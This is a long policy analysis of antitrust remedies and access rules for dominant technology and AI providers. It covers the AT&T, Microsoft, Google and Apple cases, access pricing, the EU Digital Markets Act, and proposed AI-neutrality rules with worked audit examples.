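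A forced sale removes the company's motive to exclude rivals. A company that owns a bridge but no trains has no reason to prefer one railway's trains to another's. But a sale is hard to undo, and it may split up a business that works better whole. A conduct order is easier to adjust, but the company still has a reason to get around it.

### The breakup of AT&T

The Justice Department sued AT&T in November 1974, accusing it of using its local telephone monopolies to hold back rivals in long-distance service and equipment. The two sides settled in January 1982, and Judge Harold Greene approved the settlement that August. On 1 January 1984, AT&T gave up its local companies, which became seven independent regional companies, but kept its long-distance and equipment businesses.

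The decree barred the regional companies from the main long-distance market, so they no longer gained anything by giving MCI's customers bad connections. It also required them to connect every long-distance company on equal terms. Before that, MCI's customers often had to dial a string of extra digits to make a call. AT&T's share of long-distance revenue fell from about 90% in 1984 to under 60% a decade later. Prices also fell, although part of the drop came from changes in the connection fees that regulators allowed.

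Long distance was a good candidate for competition. Nuechterlein and Shelanski (2025), in *Lessons from Telecom Regulation for Tech Competition Policy*, explain that traffic between large cities was so heavy that a newcomer could build its own network and make a profit with a small share of the customers. In local service, however, the breakup gave the wires new owners but did not create a second set, so each regional company still had a monopoly in its area.

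The breakup also needed more supervision than its supporters might have hoped. The regional companies kept asking to enter other businesses, and Greene ruled on their requests until Congress replaced the decree in 1996.

### The Microsoft decree

In June 2000, a trial judge also ordered Microsoft to split into two companies, one for Windows and one for its other software. The appeals court threw out that order in 2001 but upheld the finding that Microsoft had unlawfully protected its Windows monopoly. The Justice Department then settled, and in November 2002 a new judge approved a decree that left the company whole.

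Under the decree, Microsoft could not retaliate against PC makers that promoted rival software, and it had to let them hide the icons of its browser and similar programs. Microsoft also had to disclose the programming interfaces those programs used and license the protocols Windows computers used to communicate with its servers. A three-member technical committee checked its compliance.

Microsoft could stop retaliating immediately, but it took years to produce usable documentation for the protocols. Mainly because of that delay, a decree that was supposed to last five years didn't end until May 2011.

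It is hard to tell how much the decree achieved. Windows kept more than 90% of the PC market for most of that time, and Netscape never recovered. But Microsoft's browser lost much of its market share to Firefox and then to Google's Chrome, and Microsoft could not punish PC makers for installing either one. Firefox spread mostly through downloads, however, so it might have succeeded without the decree.

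### Google Search

The Justice Department and a group of states sued Google in October 2020. In August 2024, Judge Amit Mehta found that Google had unlawfully maintained monopolies in general search and in the text ads that appear beside search results. Google had paid browser developers, phone makers and wireless carriers to make its search engine the exclusive default. According to the Department of Justice's *Final Response Brief and Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal for the United States* (2026), these payments reached $26.3 billion in 2021, and about half of all American searches were made where Google was the paid default. Search engines improve by learning from what people search for and click on, so the contracts also kept rivals from getting the data they needed to catch up.

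The government asked the court to make Google sell Chrome. Judge Mehta refused in September 2025. Under a standard from the Microsoft case, a more drastic remedy requires clearer proof that the violation, rather than a better product, produced the monopoly, and he found the proof too weak to justify a sale.

Mehta ordered Google to share data and search results instead. The US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Final Judgment* (2025), which he signed on 5 December, contains these main duties:

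| Subject | What Google must do | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Default contracts | Stop demanding exclusivity for its search engine, browser or AI products, and limit default deals to one year | Google may still pay to be the default |
| Search index | Give rivals a list of the web pages in its index, with details such as when it last visited each one | Rivals get a single snapshot, without Google's ranking methods |
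| User data | Share the data behind certain models it uses for search, at least twice | Privacy safeguards must be ready first |
| Search results | Supply results to rivals under five-year licences | In the first year, a rival may use them for at most 40% of its US searches, and the share then falls |

The falling cap is meant to push rivals to build their own search engines. A rival that handles 100 million searches a year can at first pass 40 million to Google, but must answer the other 60 million without it.

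The government filed its complaint against Google two years before ChatGPT appeared, yet the judgment covers AI. It defines AI products by their function, which is to answer questions on a wide range of topics. Google may not require phone makers to take its Gemini app in order to get its app store, or pay them to leave out a rival's assistant. An AI developer can also receive the data and search results if it plans to compete in search or search ads.

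One clause could limit how useful this is to AI developers. Google only has to answer searches from human users, not "synthetic queries", a term missing from the judgment's list of definitions. If a person asks an assistant to compare ten hotels and the assistant runs ten searches, Google could argue that it owes no results for any of them.

According to Digiday, Mehta also turned down requests for choice screens that would ask users to pick a search engine, rules against retaliation and a general ban on self-preferencing. Google had asked for a three-year order and the government for a ten-year one. Mehta chose six years, starting in early February 2026. If Google breaks the order, the government can sue up to four years after it expires and ask for at least four more years.

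### The fight over payments

Mehta also let Google keep paying to be the default, provided it does not demand exclusivity. Suppose Google earns $50 a year from the searches on one phone, and a smaller rival would earn $20. The rival can offer the phone maker at most $20 to be the default. Google can offer $21 and still keep $29, so it wins the default without an exclusivity clause.

Mehta recognised this problem, but worried that a ban on Google's payments would hurt the phone makers and browser developers that depend on them. He said he could reconsider if competition did not recover. The Department of Justice argues on appeal that he first had to decide whether the remedy would work without a ban, and could consider harm to Google's partners only when choosing between remedies that would work. This is a strong argument, because Mehta found that continued payments might weaken the rest of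 the order.

Both sides have appealed. Google disputes the violation, the duty to share data and the order's coverage of AI companies. Bloomberg Law's *Google's 'Home Run' in US Antitrust Case Now Faces DOJ Appeal* (2026) reported that the Justice Department and a group of states filed their notices of appeal on 3 February. In its brief of 21 October 2026, the department no longer asks for the sale of Chrome. As of that date, the appeals court had not scheduled oral argument.

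The two sides are still arguing about what the order requires. Mehta left important details for later, including the privacy safeguards, the number of data releases and how quickly the 40% cap falls. More than a year after his ruling, rivals still did not know exactly what they would get. In autumn 2026, Google accused the enforcers of demanding unreasonable measures that went beyond the ruling, according to Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes*.

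### Google's advertising technology

When someone opens a news site, the site's ad server offers the empty ad space to an exchange, where advertisers bid for it while the page loads. Google owns DFP, the leading ad server for publishers, and AdX, an exchange. It also runs Google Ads, which a huge number of advertisers use to place their bids.

The Justice Department sued Google in January 2023. On 17 April 2025, Judge Leonie Brinkema ruled that Google had monopolized the markets for ad servers and exchanges and had unlawfully tied the two together. Publishers testified that they had to use Google's ad server because only it gave them full access to Google's advertisers through AdX.

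The department asked her to make Google sell AdX and later its ad server. In a short decision on 2 September 2026, she refused, and her full opinion became public two weeks later. She called a breakup "neither realistic nor needed", according to Schwartz (2026), in *Google Ad Tech Monopoly Remedies Requires Behavioral Changes With Oversight*. PPC Land's *Judge spares Google's ad exchange and rewrites its auction rules instead* lists several practical reasons:

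- There was no obvious buyer, and a purchase by Microsoft would have needed an antitrust review of its own.
- A sale would have taken three to five years in a market that changes faster than that, and appeals would have delayed it further.
- Small publishers that use Google's ad server for free might have suffered.
- Conduct rules could start to work within a year.

Brinkema also agreed with Google that courts do not normally order a sale to cure a tie (Montoya, 2026, *A Deep Dive into the Antitrust Remedies that Spared Google's Ad Tech*). This position has some logic, because a court can end a tie by making the seller offer each product separately. It is less persuasive when the tie has already driven customers away from rivals, because those customers may not return even when they are free to.

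Google must instead connect both AdX and its ad server to Prebid, a widely used open-source system that lets several exchanges compete for the same ad space. AdX must also send real-time bids to competing ad servers. Publishers can take their data with them if they leave, and Google Ads may not favour Google's own tools when it bids.

Kirkwood (2026), in *Can the EU Still Break Up Google?*, explains two older practices that Google may not use. The first, Last Look, let Google see the best bid from other exchanges before making its own, so it could beat a rival exchange's $2.00 bid with $2.01. The second was a pricing rule that stopped publishers from setting a higher minimum price for Google's exchange than for others. A publisher could not, for example, encourage competition by setting a minimum of $2.20 for Google and $2.00 for everyone else.

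A monitor and a technical committee will oversee the order for six years, and Brinkema can extend it if Google does not fully comply. The government had asked for 15 years, according to Montoya, who points out that setting up the monitoring will take up part of the six. Google has appealed. Publishers are also suing Google on their own behalf, and Law360's *Daily Mail, Publishers Fight Google's 'Multi-Year Delay'* reports that they oppose its attempt to delay their trial in the meantime.

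The case for a sale rested largely on how hard it would be to supervise Google. ABC News' *Judge orders changes to Google's digital ads business* (2026) quotes the government's warning that Google could manipulate its algorithms "in ways too difficult to detect". Brinkema saw this as distrust of Google and "an unrealistic desire for certainty". But the distrust had a basis in the evidence. Montoya notes that Google had repeatedly introduced new tactics after dropping ones its customers complained about. That history is a good reason to want a longer order, though it does not prove that a sale was workable.

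A sale is still possible in Europe, where the European Commission is pursuing Google over similar conduct and, Kirkwood reports, has not given up on a breakup. Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'* counts three attempts by American enforcers to break up large technology companies. All three failed, the third, against Meta, because the judge found no violation. Trials of Amazon and Apple are still to come.

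### AI as a reason for restraint

Both judges cited the rise of AI as one reason for leaving Google intact. Mehta thought AI companies could threaten Google's position in search. He considered it more acceptable than before for Google to keep paying for default placement, because these companies could better afford such payments than older search engines could. Brinkema accepted that AI had changed advertising technology less than search, but she feared that "imminent industry disruptions caused by AI" would overtake a long effort to break up Google's business, according to TechSpot's *A judge ruled Google broke antitrust law*.

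Critics think the judges overestimated AI. Hendrix (2026) makes this charge in the title of *AI Hype Helped Google Dodge an Antitrust Breakup. What Comes Next?* Montoya argues that search has developed in the opposite way from what Mehta expected when he ruled. ABC News reports that Alphabet, Google's parent company, gained 45% in market value in the year after that ruling, but this is weak evidence about the remedy because enthusiasm for AI also raised the share price.

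The Department of Justice draws the opposite conclusion from the same premise. It argues that if AI is the best chance of ending Google's dominance in search, Google has a strong reason to use its monopoly profits to prevent that, and the opportunity may not last.

Mehta's approach is easier to defend than Brinkema's. He treated AI as a threat to Google, but he extended his order to AI products so that Google could not use exclusive contracts to block it. He can also revisit the payments if he turns out to be wrong. Brinkema relied on a disruption that had not yet happened in the market in her case. If it never comes, Google will still own both of the products it tied together when her order expires.

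### What access should cost

An order to share a facility achieves little if the owner can choose the price. Suppose a company charges each customer 10 for a service. Per customer, the facility costs it 3 and retailing (marketing, billing and support) costs it 4, so it earns 3. A rival wants to use the facility and do its own retailing.

A court could set the access price at the facility's cost of 3. If the rival also spends 4 on retailing, it can sell for as little as 7, and competition will push the retail price down towards 7.

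The owner would object that it loses 3 whenever a customer moves to the rival, and that the access price should make up for this:

access price = facility cost + lost margin = 3 + (10 − 3 − 4) = 6

| Access price | Lowest price if the rival's retailing costs 4 | Lowest price if it costs 3 | Owner's profit on a customer who moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 6 | 0 |
| 6 | 10 | 9 | 3 |

At an access price of 6, the owner earns 3 whether a customer stays or leaves. An equally efficient rival cannot charge less than 10, so customers gain nothing. The economists William Baumol and Robert Willig defended this formula, the efficient component pricing rule, because it admits only rivals that are better at retailing than the owner. That is an advantage if the retail price is already competitive. If the retail price were 7, the formula would give an access price of 3, equal to cost. But when the retail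 price includes a monopoly profit, the formula preserves that profit.

Pricing at cost can leave out the cost of failed projects, because a court sees only the facilities that succeeded. Suppose the cost of 3 per customer is all repayment of the original investment, and one in three such projects fails and earns nothing. The successful ones must then bring in 4.5 per customer for investors to break even. If courts always set the price at 3, investors will expect to lose money and may not build the next facility.

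Mehta's order bases the price of data on cost and the price of search results on the market. Google must supply data at marginal cost, the cost of providing one more copy. That is close to zero, so rivals contribute nothing to the cost of collecting the data. Mehta protected Google's incentive to invest by limiting what it must share rather than by raising the price. For search results, rivals get terms no worse than those in Google's existing contracts. The court therefore doesn't have to calculate a price, but one that a monopolist negotiated may already include a monopoly profit.

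A court could use an AI provider's published API prices in the same way. It would then have to stop the provider from raising those prices for everyone. In the example above, raising the price from 3 to 6 would treat all outside developers equally, but they still couldn't undercut the provider's own product, because the provider would only be paying the higher price to itself.

### Sharing telephone networks after 1996

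The Telecommunications Act of 1996, the law behind *Trinko*, was the largest American experiment with access pricing. It was meant to bring competition to the local telephone monopolies left by the AT&T breakup. Newcomers could lease parts of the monopolies' networks at rates the FCC based on what an efficient network would cost to build with current technology, not on what the owners had spent.

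The law produced a decade of litigation. The FCC issued broad sharing rules in 1996, 1999 and 2003, and courts repeatedly found that it had not justified them. Nuechterlein and Shelanski, who both worked at the FCC in those years, conclude that the rules brought high costs and little competition. Newcomers could make money by reselling the old network without innovating, and both they and the incumbents had less reason to build. The share of American households with a landline fell from nearly 100% in 1996 to about 25%, but most of the customers who left went to mobile and cable companies that had built their own networks.

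Other writers view sharing rules more favourably. A 2010 review of broadband policy around the world, led by the law professor Yochai Benkler at Harvard's Berkman Center for the FCC, found that these rules had helped bring competition and lower prices to many of the countries with the best broadband. In France, for example, the newcomer Iliad leased the former monopoly's lines, installed its own equipment and later built its own fibre network. On this reading, the American rules failed partly because years of lawsuits kept newcomers from relying on them. Critics disputed the study's comparisons between countries, which differ in many ways besides their sharing rules.

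The two readings are partly compatible. Iliad succeeded by adding its own equipment and services, while a pure reseller adds very little. Nuechterlein and Shelanski cite Justice Breyer's similar point that meaningful competition is likely to emerge in the parts of a business that rivals do not share. In AI, this favours a developer that needs a model to run its own medical software over one that would resell the model under another name. It also supports Mehta's decision to reduce rivals' use of Google's results over time.

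Nuechterlein and Shelanski praise one part of the 1996 law, the right to keep a phone number when changing companies. It cost the industry relatively little, and it pressed every company to keep its customers happy. Losing an AI assistant's knowledge of one's preferences is an obstacle to switching, much as losing a phone number was. A court could order the assistant's provider to let users take that information to a competitor, which would be much simpler than making the provider share its model.

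### How Apple blunted an order

Apple has shown how a company can follow the words of a conduct order while defeating its purpose. Epic Games, the maker of Fortnite, sued Apple in August 2020 over its rules for iPhone apps. Apple took up to 30% of in-app purchases and banned developers from telling users about cheaper ways to pay elsewhere. In September 2021, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers rejected Epic's federal antitrust claims but found that this ban broke California's unfair competition law. She ordered Apple to allow links to outside payment pages.

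The order took effect in January 2024, after the Supreme Court declined to hear the case. Apple allowed the links but charged a commission of up to 27% on purchases made through them. Suppose a player buys $10 of game credits. Inside the app, Apple takes $3.00 and the developer keeps $7.00. Through a link, Apple takes $2.70, and if the developer pays another company $0.30 to process the payment, the developer still keeps $7.00 but has to do more work.

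The commission closely resembles the access price of 6 in the earlier example. Apple started with its full 30%, subtracted roughly what it saved by not processing the payment, and charged the rest. Apple also controlled how the links looked and showed users a full-screen warning before they left the app. Very few developers applied to use the links.

In April 2025, Gonzalez Rogers found that Apple had deliberately violated the order. Internal documents showed that Apple had chosen the terms knowing they would discourage developers. She prohibited any commission on linked purchases and asked federal prosecutors to consider criminal contempt charges. In December 2025, an appeals court upheld the contempt finding but held that a complete ban on commissions went too far, and sent the question of a reasonable fee back to her.

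Her original order did not address price, so Apple was able to set one that made the links pointless. A court that ordered an AI provider to open its API would run the same risk if it did not also limit the price. The order would also need a general ban on evasion, because nobody can list every tactic in advance.

### Checking an AI provider's compliance

Mehta's technical committee is an example of close supervision. Its five members can interview Google's staff, inspect its source code and handle complaints from rivals, all at Google's expense. They must also tell the government immediately if they believe Google is trying to get around the order.

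A similar committee could test whether an AI provider treated outside developers fairly, but it would have to choose its measurements carefully. Suppose 90% of requests take one second, whoever sends them. The other 10%, which are the hardest, take two seconds in the provider's own product and ten in a rival's. A monitor who checked only the median would see no difference, because it is one second for both. The averages are 1.1 and 1.9 seconds, but the gap would be larger for a rival legal assistant whose users mostly ask hard questions. The monitor would need to compare similar requests at every level of difficulty and check the accuracy of the answers as well as their speed.

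To tell a deliberate slowdown from a shortage, the monitor would also need to see how the provider assigns its computing power. It might be enough to require the provider to record why it moves capacity away from its API and keep those records for the committee.

### Slow cases and fast models

These cases took years even before the disputes about compliance began:

| Case | Complaint | Remedy ruling | Time between them | What followed |
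|---|---|---|---|---|
| AT&T | November 1974 | August 1982 | 7 years 9 months | The breakup took effect in January 1984 |
| Microsoft | May 1998 | November 2002 | 4 years 6 months | Delays over the protocols kept the decree in force until 2011 |
| Epic v. Apple | August 2020 | September 2021 | 1 year 1 month | The order took effect in January 2024, and the judge found contempt in April 2025 |
| Google Search | October 2020 | September 2025 | 4 years 11 months | Appeals and disputes over the details were continuing in October 2026 |
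| Google ad tech | January 2023 | September 2026 | 3 years 8 months | Google appealed |

AI models change much faster than this, although how much faster depends on what counts as a new generation. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-5 in August 2025, 29 months apart. The ad tech case lasted about one and a half times that long. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026 and Claude Fable 5 in June, and the case lasted about 20 times as long as the gap between them.

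A developer that loses access to a leading model may run out of money long before a trial. Interim measures are quicker. For example, the European Commission ordered Meta to reopen WhatsApp less than eight months after the company changed its terms. American courts can also issue preliminary injunctions, but they consider whether the plaintiff is likely to win, which is hard to show in a refusal-to-deal case.

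The pace of AI progress also affects how a court should word an order. A bridge is still useful after a five-year lawsuit, but a model from the year of the complaint may be nearly worthless by then. If a court had ordered Anthropic in April 2026 to supply rivals with Claude Opus 4.7, the rivals would have had an outdated model by June. A better order would entitle them to whatever model the provider's own competing product uses at the time.

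## Access rules set in advance

A legislature can avoid years of litigation over a bridge by requiring its owner, before anyone complains, to serve other railways. The duty comes from owning the bridge, so a railway that the owner turns away only has to show that the owner broke the rule. It does not have to define a market or show harm to competition.

### Common carriage

The oldest such rule is common carriage, the duty of businesses like railways and telephone companies to serve all customers on equal terms. According to *AI Neutrality*, a Vanderbilt University policy paper (Ramzanali and Rajan, 2026), English courts imposed a similar duty on inns from at least the fourteenth century. Congress applied the idea to railways in 1887 and to telephone companies in the Communications Act of 1934, which bans "unjust or unreasonable discrimination".

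Equal terms allow different prices for customers in different positions. A railway may charge more to carry grain 200 miles than 100, but it may not charge one mill $5 a ton and the mill next door $7 for the same trip. Most disputes are about whether two customers are in the same position.

In 2003, the law professor Tim Wu proposed similar rules for broadband, which he called net neutrality. The FCC adopted strict rules in 2015, repealed them in 2017 and restored them in 2024. A federal appeals court struck them down in January 2025, holding that the statute did not give the FCC the power to impose them. Companies can hardly plan around an access rule that changes with each administration, so advocates of such rules for AI usually want new legislation.

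### Which firms the Digital Markets Act covers

The EU passed such legislation, the Digital Markets Act (DMA), in 2022. The DMA covers ten types of service, including search engines, operating systems, browsers, messaging services, cloud computing and virtual assistants. A firm becomes a gatekeeper for one of these services if it has a significant impact on the EU's internal market, the service is an important gateway between businesses and users, and the firm's position is entrenched and durable.

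The European Commission presumes all three when a company and its service are large enough. HackerNoon's *European Commission Investigates Amazon, Microsoft Cloud Services Under DMA* gives two of the thresholds, 45 million monthly users and a market value of €75 billion. Annual EU turnover of €7.5 billion can replace the market value. The service also needs at least 10,000 business users a year, and it must have met both user thresholds in each of the last three years.

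A firm above these thresholds can still argue that it is not a gatekeeper. Apple notified the Commission of its advertising and maps services in November 2025 and argued that neither was an important gateway. The Commission agreed, as its *Commission finds that Apple Ads and Apple Maps should not be designated* (2026) reports. The Commission can also designate a firm below the thresholds, but only after investigating the market. At the end of 2025, the Commission was supervising seven gatekeepers (Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Booking, ByteDance, Meta and Microsoft) and 23 of their services.

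None of this requires the Commission to prove that a gatekeeper is dominant or that its conduct harms anyone. *Regulating artificial intelligence*, by the law firm Hausfeld, quotes the DMA as applying regardless of even the "potential or presumed effects" of the conduct on competition. Google's main argument in *Android Auto*, that the charging app JuicePass was growing without access to the platform, would be irrelevant under the DMA.

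### What gatekeepers must do

Three of the DMA's duties matter most for AI:

- **Interoperability.** A gatekeeper that controls an operating system or a virtual assistant must let outside developers use the same features as its own services, free of charge. Under *Android Auto*, a dominant firm may ask for an appropriate fee.
- **Data access.** A gatekeeper's search engine must give competing search engines anonymised data on what people search for, see and click on. It may charge for the data, on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms (often shortened to FRAND).
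- **No self-preferencing.** A gatekeeper may not rank its own products above similar ones from other firms. According to ICLE's *The DMA Meets the New Intermediaries*, the Commission is checking whether AI Overviews, the AI answers on Google's results pages, comply.

These duties are so specific that harmful conduct may breach none of them. Meta was already a gatekeeper for WhatsApp when it barred rival AI assistants. But the DMA requires WhatsApp only to exchange messages with other messaging services, not to carry assistants, and the Commission used Article 102 instead. In a 2026 document that ICLE quotes, the Commission concedes that the DMA cannot deal with every competition problem in AI.

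A gatekeeper that breaks the rules faces a fine of up to 10% of its worldwide turnover, or 20% for a repeated breach. After three breaches in eight years, the Commission can impose structural remedies, including a forced sale. It can also open a specification proceeding, which results in a binding decision on what a gatekeeper must do to comply, but not in a fine.

### The two Google decisions of July 2026

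On 16 July 2026, the Commission finished two specification proceedings against Google that it had opened in January. The European Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026) sets out the terms:

| | Android features | Search data |
|---|---|---|
| Who benefits | Makers of competing AI assistants | Competing search engines, including AI chatbots that offer search |
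| What Google must do | Let users start a rival assistant by voice and have it act inside other apps | Share the data it collects to improve its own search, once anonymised |
| Price | Free | Set by a formula in the decision |
| Safeguards | Protection of privacy, security and the device's integrity | Several layers of anonymisation, and a risk check on each recipient |
| Start | July 2027 | January 2027 |

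The Android decision covers 11 features, according to the European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings*. Android owners could already download a rival assistant, but it could not do some things that Google's Gemini could, such as order a taxi through another app or suggest a reply in a chat. Digital Watch's *EU Commission reviews Android DMA rules on interoperability* reports that the draft measures also covered the hardware and software resources an assistant needs to respond quickly. About 60% of smartphone users in the EU have an Android phone, so the decision removes much of the advantage that a phone maker gets by keeping this access for itself.

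The proceedings took less than six months, much faster than any of the American cases against Google. But Google has had to comply with the DMA since 7 March 2024, and Android users will not see these changes until more than three years after that date. The Commission did not have to prove an abuse, but it still had to work out the technical details. Because a specification decision carries no fine, a gatekeeper has little reason to offer more than the minimum before the Commission issues its decision.

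The search decision resembles Judge Mehta's order in the United States, which also makes Google share data with AI companies that compete in search. The weak point of the European version may be its risk check, which lets Google first assess whether sharing data with a particular company would pose a serious risk to cybersecurity or data protection. Because Google makes the first judgment about the safety of its own competitors, the Commission will have to watch how often Google turns them away.

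### Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds

In November 2025, the European Commission began investigating whether Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Microsoft Azure should be designated as gatekeepers for cloud computing. In June 2026, it reached the preliminary view that they should, although neither service meets the numerical thresholds. The Commission's *Commission reaches preliminary position that Amazon's and Microsoft's market leading cloud services* (2026) gives several reasons. AWS and Azure have long been the two largest clouds in the EU, and their customers find it costly to leave. AI tools have become a decisive factor when customers choose a cloud, and the two companies appear to keep much of the new demand for AI within their own ecosystems.

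In *EU set to name AWS and Azure DMA gatekeepers in November*, Stan (2026) cited a Bloomberg report of 2 October that the Commission planned to designate both services as gatekeepers the following month. The decision was still a draft, and its date could slip. Once designated, Amazon and Microsoft would have six months to comply with the DMA.

These investigations show how much further the DMA reaches than Article 102. AWS has about a quarter of worldwide cloud spending, so a claim that it is dominant would probably fail, but it would still have duties under the DMA if designated a gatekeeper.

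It is less clear what those duties would achieve. Foo's *EU targets Amazon, Microsoft cloud units for Big Tech “gatekeeper” rules* lists limits on self-preferencing and requirements on interoperability and data portability. But the DMA's main interoperability duty applies to operating systems and virtual assistants, and its ban on self-preferencing mostly covers rankings. The DMA may therefore not help a start-up that waits months for processors while the cloud company serves its own AI team first. The Commission seems aware of the problem, because it opened a third investigation, into whether the existing duties work for cloud computing.

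AWS objects that another EU law, the Data Act, already regulates the cloud, and that more rules could deter investment in Europe. The first point has some merit because the Data Act requires cloud companies to let customers switch providers, but the Act does not address cloud companies favouring their own AI products.

### Whether AI assistants are covered

The duties that apply to a designated service also cover AI features inside it. A stand-alone assistant such as ChatGPT is covered only if it fits one of the ten types of service and the Commission designates it.

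The closest type is the virtual assistant, which the DMA defines as software that processes requests or questions and, on that basis, gives access to other services or controls connected devices. An assistant that books taxis and buys groceries fits this definition well, but a chatbot that only answers questions may not. According to ICLE, some lawyers think the definition already covers AI agents, while others want the Commission to investigate whether the list needs new types.

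*AI assistants face EU review for possible ‘gatekeeper’ designation* (Crofts, 2026) reported in June that large technology companies were telling EU officials how many people used their assistants. At the end of July, the Commission said that a designation was "possible", according to *ChatGPT and Roblox in the EU’s sights* (Bonini, 2026).

The Commission has since designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine under a different law, the Digital Services Act. That law deals with illegal content and risks to the public and does not give competitors access. The Next Web's *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA* reports that ChatGPT had 159 million monthly users, more than three times the DMA's threshold. The decision does not settle ChatGPT's status under the DMA, though OpenAI may now find it harder to argue that its product is unrelated to search.

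If the Commission designated ChatGPT as a virtual assistant under the Digital Markets Act, OpenAI would have to give outside services free access to the same ChatGPT features that its own services use. That would help a travel company that wants ChatGPT to make bookings. It would do much less for a developer like Windsurf, the coding tool that lost its access to Anthropic's models, because a model rented through an API does not clearly fit any of the ten types of service the Act covers.

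### AI Neutrality

Ramzanali and Rajan want Congress to fill that gap. Their draft statute covers anyone who offers a foundation model (a large model that others can adapt to many tasks) and anyone who owns or controls such a provider. It applies to providers of any size and doesn't require them to be designated first. The central rule borrows the language of the 1934 act and bans unjust or unreasonable discrimination among "similarly situated" customers in price, access, speed, reliability and the versions of a model they can use. The provider's own applications count as customers, as do those of its investors, its partners and the companies it invests in.

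A provider's investments can create the same conflict of interest as its own products. For example, OpenAI's start-up fund has invested in Harvey, which makes legal software using models from OpenAI and other companies. Nothing in current law stops OpenAI from giving Harvey faster service than other legal start-ups.

The draft also bans five specific practices:

- bundling a model with a product that is not needed to provide it
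- favouring affiliated companies when computing power is short
- charging customers for switching models or using several at once
- using confidential information about a customer's app to compete with it
- making access conditional on any of these practices

Providers would have to publish their prices, their rules on service quality and their reasons for denying service. They could still sell faster service at a higher price, as long as they offered it on the open market. The draft does not specify who would enforce these rules. Congress could assign enforcement to the FTC, the FCC or a new agency, and could let states and private parties sue.

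The shortage rule responds to a problem that has already occurred in cloud computing. Ramzanali and Rajan cite an FTC finding that a large cloud company gave a start-up lower priority for leading chips to serve a partner that developed models. The draft would not have covered that case if the cloud company offered no model of its own, but a model provider could ration its API in the same way.

Ramzanali and Rajan say that their rule would have stopped Anthropic from cutting off Windsurf. That is probably right, but the case would depend on the meaning of "similarly situated". Anthropic would argue that a customer about to join OpenAI was not in the same position as Cursor, an independent coding tool. A regulator could answer that Windsurf used Claude for the same purpose, and that nobody had completed a purchase. OpenAI never bought Windsurf. Google hired its chief executive and other leaders,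 and another coding company bought the rest.

The draft's wording needs work. The draft defines a foundation model as a component that uses "computational, statistical, or machine-learning techniques" to turn inputs into outputs, a definition that could include a spam filter. The bundling ban does not require market power and has no exception for products that are also sold separately, so it might prohibit an office suite with a built-in assistant. Under the security exception, nothing in the law requires a provider to "protect against malicious" activity. The exception is clearly meant to let a provider refuse service for that reason, but it is not worded that way.

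The last mistake could matter for dangerous models. Anthropic discriminated in access when it gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations. Under this draft, it would have had to argue that the discrimination was reasonable or that the excluded customers were not similarly situated. Congress could remove that uncertainty by expressly allowing providers to restrict releases for safety reasons, provided that they apply the same published criteria to competitors.

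### Neutral Inference

Besanson and Celani propose a narrower rule, Neutral Inference, to deal with the incentive that Besanson's formal model describes, in which a provider gains by serving its rivals badly. It would apply to a provider only after evidence of three things:

1. A meaningful set of products depends on its inference and would be costly to move.
2. Its service has stayed clearly better than close substitutes on measures that customers pay for, such as reliability.
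3. It has expanded into important products that compete with its API customers and influence which services users reach.

Such a provider would have three duties. It could not give its own products materially better service than similar outside customers get, after allowing for real differences in cost and risk. It would have to offer similar buyers fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory (FRAND) terms, with a fast way to settle disputes. And if its model chooses tools or services for users, the provider would have to record those choices.

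Each record would list the eligible services, any ranking the model gave them, the one it chose, and whether a commercial relationship affected the result. Suppose an assistant handles 1,000 hotel requests. Its provider's own travel service is the best match for 300 of them, but the assistant picks it 620 times. No single user could see this pattern, but auditors could find it by comparing the options and outcomes in the records, without reading the model's reasoning.

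The triggers avoid arguments about market definition, and they can apply even when rivals have a substitute. But Besanson and Celani give no numerical thresholds, so a regulator would have to decide how many products make a meaningful set and how long a lead has to last. Since the lead in the business market has already passed from one provider to another, a provider could plausibly argue that it does not meet the second trigger.

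### Working through an audit

Suppose a provider meets the triggers, and auditors spend a week timing requests. They look at the slowest 1%, because a few long delays can ruin a product that usually works well. In the provider's own app, 1% of requests take longer than 2.0 seconds. For a similar outside customer, 1% take longer than 2.5 seconds. The gap is

(2.5 − 2.0) / 2.0 = 25%

Besanson and Celani suggest a threshold of 15% over a rolling period of seven days. In this example, the customer's figure may not exceed 2.3 seconds, so the provider appears to have failed. But the auditors must first rule out innocent causes. They do this by repeating the test with one more difference removed each time:

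| Difference removed | How | Provider's app | Outside customer | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 2.00 s | 2.50 s | 25% |
| Region | Send both sets of requests from the same place | 2.00 s | 2.42 s | 21% |
| Load | Send them at the same moment | 2.00 s | 2.38 s | 19% |
| Service tier | Use an account on the fastest tier | 2.00 s | 2.38 s | 19% |
| Request type | Send identical requests | 2.00 s | 2.34 s | 17% |
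| Stored results | Send only requests that nobody has made before | 2.09 s | 2.34 s | 12% |
| Location of the app | Start timing when a request reaches the model's servers | 2.07 s | 2.20 s | 6% |

The tier makes no difference because the customer was already paying for the fastest one. After all six checks, the gap is 6%, and the provider passes. If the gap had stayed at 17% all week, the provider would have needed a documented, objective reason, such as a written policy of serving hospitals first, regardless of who makes their software.

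Besanson and Celani treat the last two rows, stored results and a location close to the model, as legitimate efficiencies, and the audit should not punish a provider for them. But if the provider could sell the same arrangements to outside customers and refuses, the difference results from its own choice. A regulator should therefore check whether customers can buy these arrangements before removing them from the comparison.

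A fixed threshold also misses long-lasting gaps that fall below it. A provider that kept its rivals 14% slower for years would pass every audit, although the rivals might lose more customers that way than from a 20% gap lasting eight days. Auditors also need large samples, because the slowest 1% of 1,000 requests is only ten requests, and two or three unusual delays could change the result. A provider that recognised the auditors' accounts could serve them quickly, so some tests should run through real customers' accounts.

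### Objections and replies

ICLE argues that it is too early to set access rules for AI in advance, because technology and business models are still changing and regulators may mistake a temporary lead for lasting power. Ramzanali and Rajan reply that temporary leads can do permanent damage. They describe a "serial monopoly", in which one provider after another holds the best model for a few months and can use that time to cripple the applications that depend on it. Permanent damage is plausible for a start-up that runs out of money while cut off, but less so for one that can switch to another model in a week.

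ICLE also accepts that waiting is risky, because new gatekeepers may become entrenched before anyone acts. The disagreement is therefore mostly about timing, and Neutral Inference handles timing better than AI Neutrality. Its rules would apply to a provider only once customers depend on it, whereas the Vanderbilt draft would bind a ten-person start-up from its first sale.

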